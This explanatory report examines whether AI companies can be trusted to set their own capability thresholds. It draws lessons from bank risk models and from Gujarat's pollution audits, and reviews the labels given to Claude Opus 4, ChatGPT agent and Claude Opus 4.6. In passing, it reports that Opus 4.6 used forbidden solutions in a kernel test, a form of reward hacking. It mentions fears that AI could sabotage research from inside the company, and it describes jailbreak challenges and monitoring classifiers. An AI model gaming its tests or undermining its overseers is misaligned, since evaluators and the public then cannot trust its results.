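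Anthropic's first policy measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used in training with how efficiently the developer uses it. Anthropic would test at least once for every fourfold increase, and aimed to have the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

If danger begins at 120 units, a sixfold buffer puts the alarm at 20. A model just below 20 passes, and its next test comes at 80 at the latest, which is high enough to set off the alarm but still below the danger point. With a threefold buffer, the alarm would be at 40, and a model that passed just below it might not be tested again until 160, when it would already be dangerous. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the fourfold step between tests.

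Such a buffer can absorb a good deal of bias. If testers who want a low result rate the model at 60 when it is really at 80, they will still trigger an alarm set at 20. They would have to underestimate the model by a factor of more than four to miss the alarm.

The margin on the other side is smaller, since the model at 80 is only a factor of 1.5 away from danger. After its release, users may discover better prompts or tools that improve it as much as a larger training run would. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for such discoveries and treating test results as valid for a limited time.

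A more basic difficulty is that the company has to estimate where the 120 is, so the size of the buffer is also a matter of judgement. In biology, for example, testers may be reassured if novices using the model perform well below the level of experts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. If a moderately competent amateur could already do serious harm, the apparently comfortable margin would not exist. The Forum's report doesn't give detailed guidance on when an ability becomes concerning enough to need more safeguards.

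A buffer also fails if the company doesn't act on the warning. Under the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, which Karnofsky quotes, if a model reached the warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company would halt deployment or development, or take other steps such as introducing more precise tests. More testing is sensible when the warning is meant to come early. But it replaces a fixed rule with a new judgement about how much of the buffer is left, made by people who now know what the company would lose by halting.

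Companies may remain uncertain about a model's risk for a long time. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. Anthropic was still in it nine months after adopting the precautionary label for Claude Opus 4, despite running a large controlled trial. The longer such a label stays in place without any visible harm, the easier it becomes to dismiss it as a false alarm.

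### The harm of labelling too high

Critics point to the harm that a low label does to other people. Defenders reply that a high label harms other people too. It can lead to safeguards that block a biologist's question about a pathogen or a security worker's attempt to test a network, and it can delay a model's release and any benefits the model would bring.

Karnofsky writes that handling complaints about wrongly blocked requests and applications for exemptions became a routine part of running Anthropic's classifiers. He is "pretty uncertain" whether protecting the models so heavily against a few kinds of misuse was worth the energy. He also worries that the effort to protect model weights drew attention away from routine security improvements that would have helped against many threats. If so, giving a model a high capability classification can make a company less safe in some respects.

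Amodei fears that regulators will hold up treatments that AI helps to discover. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. However, he says he worries more about excessive delay for the products of AI than for AI itself. He wants regulators to treat the models like aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they enter service, so his argument gives little support to classifying models leniently.

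The strength of this reply depends on how much customers lose. If a high label in the earlier model cost them 1.2 billion dollars, the public cutoff would be 25 per cent (1,250 ÷ 5,000), the same as the company's, and the conflict of interest would disappear. With even larger losses, a selfish company would label its models too high. But customers who lost that much would buy less, which would make a high label more expensive for the company and raise its cutoff again. Companies also already hear from blocked customers every day, while the possible victims of a low label can't complain because they don't yet know who they are.

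### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think AI companies have an incentive to overstate the dangers of their models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in regulation that would sideline its competitors. Daily Sabah reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said in June 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", as both had just filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing.

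Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that cheaper rivals threaten their business and lawmakers shouldn't let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious because the calls to slow down came as Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price. She too thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones.

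The companies reject the charge. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had called for regulation for several years, well before any listing. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to the company's recent pause in training and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

These complaints all concern general warnings that AI may soon improve itself, that the industry should slow down, or that freely available models are dangerous, not labels. Such warnings don't commit the company to anything, whereas a label applies to a particular product and brings classifiers, restrictions and perhaps a halt. Sacks's explanation fits labels especially poorly, since a high label on Claude burdens Anthropic but not its competitors.

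Marcus's explanation applies better here, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. If a high label brought publicity worth 20 million dollars and the extra safeguards cost only 5 million, the company would profit from the label even if the model were harmless. If the label meant a halt costing 500 million, the publicity would not make up for the loss. A company that cared only about money could therefore exaggerate the danger when a high label is cheap and understate it when the label is expensive, so both groups of critics could be right.

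By the same logic, a company can gain from warning loudly about AI while classifying its own models as low-risk. It can tell legislators that models may soon help to kill millions of people, and tell customers that the model on sale today is below the threshold. Both statements may be true, and together they earn the company a reputation for caution while its product stays free of restrictions. However, a company that has frightened the public will face more scrutiny when it rules out dangerous capabilities, and it may also get the laws it asks for. Amodei's proposal would apply to models above a set amount of computing, so it would spare small developers and give the government power over Anthropic's own releases, which suggests that the aim is not only to burden rivals.

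A better sign of such a strategy would be a company that welcomes scrutiny in public but limits it in private. In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared for their trade secrets. That worry is legitimate, but evaluators may need some of the same information about how a model works to judge its risk. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said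 it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

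## What happened when banks and factories measured their own risk

Banks and factories have a similar conflict of interest, and researchers have compared what they reported with what happened. These comparisons show whether the incentive biases reports, and by how much.

### Banks that estimate the risk of their own loans

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital because a bank's failure hurts people other than its owners. Banks usually prefer to hold less against each loan so that the same capital can support more lending. Under the Basel rules, an international standard first agreed in 1988, the minimum depends on a risk weight for each loan. The first version sorted loans into a few broad classes with fixed weights, which gave banks a reason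 to pick the riskiest and best-paying loans in each class. Basel II, introduced in 2007, therefore let banks with approved systems use their own models to estimate each borrower's risk.

The most important estimate is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within the next year. A formula converts this probability into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted loan. For an unsecured loan of 100 euros to a firm with a 0.38 per cent chance of default, the risk weight is about 65 per cent and the bank needs about 5.20 euros of capital. If the chance were 0.49 per cent, the bank would need about 5.85 euros.

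Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German corporate loans from 2008 to 2012, using the central bank's register of large loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the 45 banks that had chosen the new system had loans under both it and the old one. The banks estimated default probabilities for both sets of loans, but the estimates affected required capital only under the new system. The researchers could therefore compare estimates for the same firm in the same year between a bank whose required capital depended on its estimate and a bank whose required capital did not.

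The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower and also less accurate. Banks predicted that 1.8 per cent of the loans under the new system would default, and 2.6 per cent did. For the loans still under the old system, they predicted that 2.6 per cent would default, and 2.2 per cent did. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the capital requirement had followed actual defaults, the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros, an increase of 76 per cent over what they were required to hold for the unsecured part of these loans. Most of the shortfall came from the loans that banks had rated safest.

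| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of those reported | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from banks' reports | The same, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

A recession, which can make even an honest bank underestimate defaults, does not easily explain the gap between the two sets of estimates. It should have affected both sets, and the gap lasted through the recovery. Banks that were short of capital had more to gain from low estimates, and they gave lower ones than other banks did for the same firm in the same year. Banks also charged more interest on the loans under the new system (8.8 per cent on average, against 7.9), which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported. The interest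 rates are weaker evidence than the defaults, because the researchers had to infer them from repayment records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

The results don't show that anyone deliberately falsified an estimate. When a loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not fall significantly. The errors were concentrated in new loans, where loan officers may have left out unfavourable impressions that no supervisor could check. The errors could also have arisen without any intention to mislead. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model will tend to win the loan, and only its estimate enters the register. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates are evidence that this is not the whole explanation, but they say they are not alleging fraud.

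Large loans in the United States are often shared among several banks, each of which has to estimate the same borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared estimates from fifteen very large banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25 per cent below the median, and another's were 69 per cent above it.

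Banks with less capital tended to give the lower estimates. Across whole loan portfolios, the default probabilities estimated by a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by a full percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by about a third. The published version of the study, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same conclusion about banks with less capital.

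Plosser and Santos did not check the estimates against later defaults, so their study shows which banks were more optimistic than others, but not which were wrong. A bank's estimates fell relative to other banks' when its own capital ratio fell. A permanently bold attitude, which might lead a bank both to hold less capital and to worry less about borrowers, would not explain that change. Incompetence is a poor explanation too, because it should produce errors in both directions. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks apparently set rates using information they left out of their reports.

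The two studies differ on which loans are most affected. The German banks underestimated risk most for the safest borrowers, while the American banks with little capital lowered their estimates most for riskier ones. Both teams explain their result by the same formula, in which required capital rises steeply at low default probabilities and more slowly at high ones. The explanation for the German banks is that a small reduction in a safe borrower's estimate saves a lot of capital, so the temptation is greater, while the explanation for the American banks is that they have to reduce a risky borrower's estimate further to save the same amount. Both explanations are reasonable, but because the incentive could explain either pattern, neither pattern is strong evidence for it. The finding that banks short of capital report less risk is firmer because it appears in both studies.

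Other research suggests that the bias may not be universal. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their estimates for the same loans differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links the spread of estimates to differences between credit models and to private information, as well as to incentives, so one low estimate is weak evidence of a bank's motives.

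### Limits on what a bank can gain

Regulators tightened their oversight of banks' risk models without waiting for proof that banks had understated risk on purpose. According to Eurofi (2024), the Basel Committee, which writes the standards, had found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets during the financial crisis. Its final Basel III package of 2017 set stricter minimum values for default estimates and more detailed instructions for making them. That year, the European Central Bank also began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

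The package also included an output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. A&O Shearman's *Basel III Finally Finalized* gives the floor as 72.5 per cent of the requirement under the regulators' standard method. If the standard method requires 100 million euros of capital and the bank's models produce a figure of 50 million, the bank must still hold 72.5 million. The floor reduces the reward for a biased estimate even if supervisors don't detect the bias. It also penalises a bank whose loans really are as safe as its models estimate.

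The floor was the most contentious part of the package. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reports that disagreement over its level delayed the agreement by a year. The European Union planned to phase the floor in from 50 per cent in 2025 to the full figure in 2030, according to Burness Paull's *Reforms of EU banking rules*. *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that American regulators had fought to include the floor but later abandoned it.

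Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They doubt that having supervisors supply the models would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their behaviour to those models too.

### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules include some safeguards. For example, an audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to work as an auditor.

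Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system for two years. In the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer shop for a lenient one.
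- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. It averaged 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that factories usually paid, which was probably less than an honest audit cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more.

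The researchers also ordered backchecks at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of factories as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as just below it (between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit). The backchecks found 19 per cent of factories in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Honest mistakes would not cluster just under a legal limit, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors had invented readings. This is much clearer evidence of intent than either bank study provides.

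Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks found it. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement was not simply the result of better auditors moving to the better-paid work.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system, mainly because the worst polluters had cut their emissions to water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off utilities, for factories far above the limit. About one factory in ten had its utilities cut off in the year before the trial.

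The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this payment had its own effect, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. Gujarat was also not a typical case, because the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers before the trial that the audits were unreliable. The result shows how badly such a system can fail and that different incentives can fix much of the problem, but not how often other systems fail.

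### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The bank studies are especially good evidence for one part of the case against self-set thresholds. Banks reported more favourable results where such results were worth more to them, and this could happen without fraud. It is much harder to infer from these studies how large the effect would be among AI developers.

The researchers could detect bias because they could observe the outcome. They could see whether a loan defaulted, and a college could measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later. A catastrophe caused with a model's help may never happen, even if the company was wrong to call the model safe. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of one at 0.1 per cent for each of ten models, when it is really 1 per cent. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99 per cent if the company is right and 90 per cent if it is wrong,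 so such a year is only weak evidence about whether the estimate is ten times too low. With hundreds of thousands of loan records, Behn and colleagues could detect an error of less than a factor of two.

An outsider can still repeat an AI company's tests, as the colleges repeated the auditors' readings. That would expose a false score or weak elicitation. But the colleges measured the same quantity that Gujarat's law limited, whereas an AI threshold concerns how much a model would help a real attacker, which the tests measure only indirectly. Two honest testers could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

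The incentive also works differently when there are only a few thresholds. A German bank saved some capital every time it lowered an estimate, so it could gain from thousands of small adjustments that were hard to notice. An AI company gains only if understating a model's ability changes the model's label, so it has a strong reason to do so only near a threshold, where a single judgement might let it avoid a costly delay. As with Gujarat's pollution limits, understatement might produce a cluster of results just below the line. Such a cluster would be weak evidence, because a company releases only a few leading models a year and honest testing could produce the same pattern as improving models approach a threshold.

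Public scrutiny should make AI companies more honest in labeling their models than banks were in estimating risk. A bank's estimate for one borrower is confidential, while a new AI model attracts journalists, rival companies and researchers who look for mistakes in its safety report. Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about whom outsiders know more. However, outsiders usually see an AI model with its safeguards on, and companies withhold some details of their weapons tests. Banks also faced official scrutiny that AI companies mostly lack. Supervisors had to approve every risk model but still missed the bias. They examined the models one at a time and did not see the interest rates that made the banks' reports look suspicious.

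Those interest rates suggest a way to look for bias in AI labels without waiting for a disaster. The banks judged the same risk twice, once for the regulator and once to set a price, and only the first judgement affected their required capital. An AI company also makes decisions that depend on a model's abilities but don't determine its label, such as how closely to monitor the model when its own staff use it. If a company concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability but takes precautions internally as though it had it, the mismatch would need an explanation. The explanation could be innocent, because extra caution inside the company may be a small burden compared with a delayed release.

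## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: the higher label adopted without proof

In 2025, two companies gave their models the higher label without having shown that the models met the threshold for it. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse websites and run code for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. Defenders of self-set thresholds often cite these decisions, because a company that chose labels to suit its commercial interests should have preferred the lower one. How much the decisions weaken the critics' case depends on what evidence each company had and how much the label burdened it.

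### The weapons tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's most direct test was a controlled trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of eight to ten contract workers had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

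By Anthropic's figures, the control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threat analysis associated a fivefold improvement over 2023 tools with significant additional risk, and an improvement of 2.8 times or less with minimal risk. The result was below the 2.8 threshold, but by too small a margin to support a rule-out. If the control group had averaged 20 per cent, the ratio would have been 3.15. In a group of eight to ten people, one or two unusually good plans can shift the average that much.

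Other test results were mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that red-teamers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of acquiring a weapon. But the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding, and it did about as well as its predecessor on short computational biology tasks.

Anthropic could therefore have stressed the critical errors and the trial result to rule out the need for the higher label, and few outsiders could have contradicted it. It didn't, which is evidence against the view that companies will always use their discretion to get the lower label.

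Anthropic's policy required this decision. Under the version of 14 May 2025, the company had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could make the case that the model was sufficiently far below it. According to a footnote, there might be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but Anthropic still could not rule out the risk. A rule like this helps to counter the incentive to under-classify, because doubt leads to the higher label, but some incentive remains because the company still decides how much doubt is enough to require that label.

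Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and kept it under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic said Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly on the weapons tests and did not approach the threshold. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that anyone could rule out that it had reached the threshold with the evidence available, since models already beat expert virologists on some of the best proxy tests. Sonnet 4 was also cheaper and meant for heavier everyday use, so running classifiers on all its traffic would probably have been a larger burden. Both the test results and the incentive favoured the lower label, so we can't tell from this case which of them led Anthropic to choose it.

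### Safeguards built before the label

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next top model, Claude Opus 4, the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before its policy required them, and it expected to need practice. It paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers while they protected the older model, and used what it learned to fix weaknesses.

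By the time Anthropic had to choose a label, it had already spent much of the money and could not recover it by choosing the lower one. It still had to pay for running the classifiers and for security staff. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

Without the early start, the same label could have had serious consequences for Anthropic. The policy allowed temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those had not been enough, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model until the safeguards were ready, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also have had to pause training on any model at least as capable until it met the security standard. Anthropic thought the harsher steps would rarely be necessary.

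This makes the decision to build the safeguards better evidence of good faith than the decision to apply the label. A company looking for excuses would have put off the work, because once the safeguards exist it can no longer claim that they would take too long to build. But Anthropic could also have started early out of self-interest, since it expected a model to reach the threshold soon and being unprepared would have hurt it far more.

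Anthropic again judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. In 2023, it promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. By 2025, the standard required the model to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. The report acknowledges that stricter readings are possible, but rejects them partly because their burden would be out of proportion to their benefits. This is reasonable, since no classifier stops every attack, but it means that the burden of stricter safeguards helped to determine what the higher label required.

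An earlier version of the classifiers did well in a public challenge, in which Anthropic asked people to bypass them and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and their tricks usually produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model would give. But the classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, and it acknowledged that they might be easier to defeat than the ones in the challenge.

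### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision when it launched ChatGPT agent in July. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help novices enough to meet the High threshold in biology, but it adopted the label as a precaution.

OpenAI's evidence was less direct than Anthropic's. It came from tests in which the model answered questions or worked through laboratory problems, and from the judgement of outside experts. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies lists Anthropic's planning trial but no human uplift trial for OpenAI. So OpenAI accepted the higher label without measuring how much the model helped people. This was cautious if the alternative was to assume the model was safe until a trial proved otherwise. It also means that outsiders can learn little from the label about how dangerous the model was.

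The main safeguards were ready at launch, and OpenAI had been preparing them for months. In February it had warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In April it began using a monitor to block dangerous conversations with its o3 and o4-mini models. In June it announced that it expected future models to reach High and described the protections it was building. ChatGPT agent had two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI had also trained the agent to refuse harmful requests and could ban users who kept making them.

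Anthropic's example may have made OpenAI's decision easier. After one leading company had adopted a precautionary label for weapons risk, a rival with a similarly capable model would have had to explain why it was more confident. Greenblatt had written in May that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to cross Anthropic's threshold, but had much weaker protections.

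Both companies released the model on the day they announced its label, so neither label delayed a publicly known launch. In the simple model of a company's decision, having the safeguards already built lowered the cutoff for choosing the high label from a 25 per cent chance of danger to 2.5 per cent. A company that cared only about money could therefore have made both choices, and an honest company would have made them too, so the two cases can't distinguish between these explanations. The cases do refute the cruder claim that companies will always say a model is below the threshold when nobody can prove otherwise. They provide much less evidence about what a company will do when the label would force it to stop, as in OpenAI's later decisions about cyber abilities.

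### The security standard changes before the release

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against theft of the model's weights by its own employees may not have been ready when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic changed the part of its security standard that covers such theft on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release.

| Version of the policy | Insiders the standard covers | Insiders it leaves out |
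|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Most insiders | Highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised |
| 14 May 2025 | Insiders with no access, lasting or temporary, to systems that process model weights | Insiders who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access, and any insider whom a state has compromised |

The March text required Anthropic to guard against an ordinary engineer who worked with the weights and decided to sell them. The May text dropped that requirement, although Anthropic still promised protection against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. The effect depends on how many people can get access. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees can request it, the exception is narrow, but if 500 can, the exception covers half the staff.

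Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of amateurs using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. It also thought too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. The same security standard applied to AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research. At that threshold, Anthropic was worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

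Greenblatt disputed both parts of this. He argued that a valuable model attracts thieves who have no interest in weapons, and that a stolen copy could spread to amateurs. A less careful company or a hostile state could also use a stolen research model to speed up its own AI development. Hackers commonly break in through an employee's account, so he found it hard to see how Anthropic could be well protected against organised crime while its security standard left out many of the employees with access. Because ASL-3 security had to suffice until a model reached the next thresholds, the weaker standard could end up protecting models much more capable than Claude Opus 4.

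His more serious concern was the timing. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If Anthropic reached that conclusion before it revised the policy on 14 May, and its protections met only the revised standard, it had broken its own policy for a time. Greenblatt did not claim to know that it had. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it might have temporarily closed a gap found in a late security review. It might also have reached its conclusion about the model after the revision, but that would have been at most eight days before the release, which he thought would be bad in a different way.

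The revision fits the critics' argument better than any other part of the case. Anthropic already had the classifiers ready, and they protected a product it wanted to sell. But under the policy, the security standard determined whether Anthropic could go on training models as capable as Claude Opus 4, so failing to meet it could have been much more damaging. Anthropic kept the higher label and made one of its duties easier to meet. Its reasons are plausible for the weapons threshold, and Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that strong security matters less there. He didn't think a temporary gap in the protection of Claude Opus 4 was a great danger, and he considered other companies' security commitments worse. But the same reasons applied in March, and Anthropic acted on them only when it was about to have to meet the standard.

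### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". At the time, ASL-4 meant both a more dangerous class of model and the safeguards for it. Anthropic promised to describe the abilities that would put a model in that class and the tests that would give early warning of them. It wanted rules always to be in place for its next model.

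Such a promise stops a company from choosing the next level's tests based on a new model's scores. It also makes the company face the burden of the next level's safeguards while the danger is still distant.

Anthropic had dropped the promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4. In its changelog entry for 31 March 2025, it explained that the commitment would add unnecessary complexity because dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The May policy did define higher thresholds, including one for models that could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the abilities of a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic expected this threshold to require the ASL-4 safeguards, but said only that it planned to describe them in a future update.

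Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, argued that Anthropic had broken one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which the current policy did not set out in detail, and asked what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not change the policy at any time, because the board had to approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

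The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic's main web page on past versions did not mention the change, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page did, as Obsolete acknowledged in a correction. Obsolete was right that Anthropic had dropped its original promise. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against the higher thresholds before releasing it and described those tests in the report published with the model, but it was no longer required to define such tests before training a model of this kind. The board's approval shows that Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy, but the board is part of the company that benefits from the change.

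The policy required Anthropic to show that any model it moved up to ASL-3 did not also need ASL-4, and Anthropic announced that it had ruled this out for Claude Opus 4. It was probably right, because a model whose plans contained critical errors was unlikely to give a team of junior biologists the capabilities of a state weapons programme. But failing to rule out ASL-4 would have been far more disruptive than adopting ASL-3, because the ASL-3 safeguards were largely in place and Anthropic had not yet even specified those for ASL-4. Anthropic would have to make the same judgement about later models on evidence much closer to the threshold, and without a commitment to define its tests before training.

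## Claude Opus 4.6: a threshold ruled out by a staff survey

In February 2026, nine months after Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which was much closer to one of the company's higher thresholds. That threshold, AI R&D-4, covers models that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. In the *System Card* (2026) published with the model, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, based mainly on a survey of sixteen employees. Five of them had at first answered that the model could already replace such a researcher or probably could within three months.

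Anthropic watches for this ability because automated research could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. A model able to do a researcher's job unaided could also do a lot of harm if it pursued its own goals.

### Tests the model had outgrown

Anthropic had built two sets of research tasks to help rule out AI R&D-4. The first consists of six engineering problems, most with an expert's solution for comparison. The second combines scaled-down versions of Anthropic researchers' own projects into a single score. Anthropic also ran an older test of software repairs, which belongs to a lower threshold.

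| Task | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up kernels, the low-level code that does an AI system's heavy calculation | 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, 190-fold with the standard one | 100-fold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34-fold | 4-fold |
| Building a scaffold that improves a weaker model | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| Training a four-legged robot to move (two versions) | 20.96 and 21.99 | 12 |
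| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 65.8% of the complex tests | 90% |
| Small research projects, combined score | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Repairing real software, lower threshold | 21.24 of 45 problems on average | 22.5 |

The kernel result worried Anthropic most. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours, a full working week. The 427-fold result was far above that. The experimental scaffold more than doubled the result with the same model, which Anthropic took as a sign that current tools might be limiting performance more than the model itself.

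Some of the scores should be read with caution. Anthropic found that the model had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test. The company also admitted that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the tests used to evaluate the model. Anthropic didn't think either problem had distorted the overall findings.

High scores on these tasks don't show that a model can do a researcher's job. Anthropic designed the second set so that a low score would be strong evidence against AI R&D-4, while a score above 0.6 would only call for closer scrutiny. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604. The engineering problems have clear goals and take an expert a week at most, whereas a researcher works for months on less clearly defined problems. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were saturated and decided to stop using the first set.

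That left Anthropic without a test of long, ill-defined work. It wrote that it might build harder tasks, but that measuring the model's effect on real research could be quicker and eventually more accurate than any fixed set of problems. It looked at how staff used the model for programming and found a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Still, it based the decision primarily on the survey. Other developers were running out of tests too. Chris Painter of METR wrote at the time that the field had to choose between quick, rough surveys of researchers and trials that were very slow and expensive.

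### How five answers became none

Earlier surveys at Anthropic had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude. This one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic saw arguments for both approaches. Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, which can make a model look closer to replacing everyone than it is, but people who seldom use a model can't know much about its limits.

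The broader sample suits a threshold about replacing researchers in general, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of earlier surveys. The sixteen respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. Anthropic described these estimates as more modest than before, but a group with fewer enthusiasts would probably have given lower figures even if the model had been considerably better.

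The crucial question was whether three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools could make Claude Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

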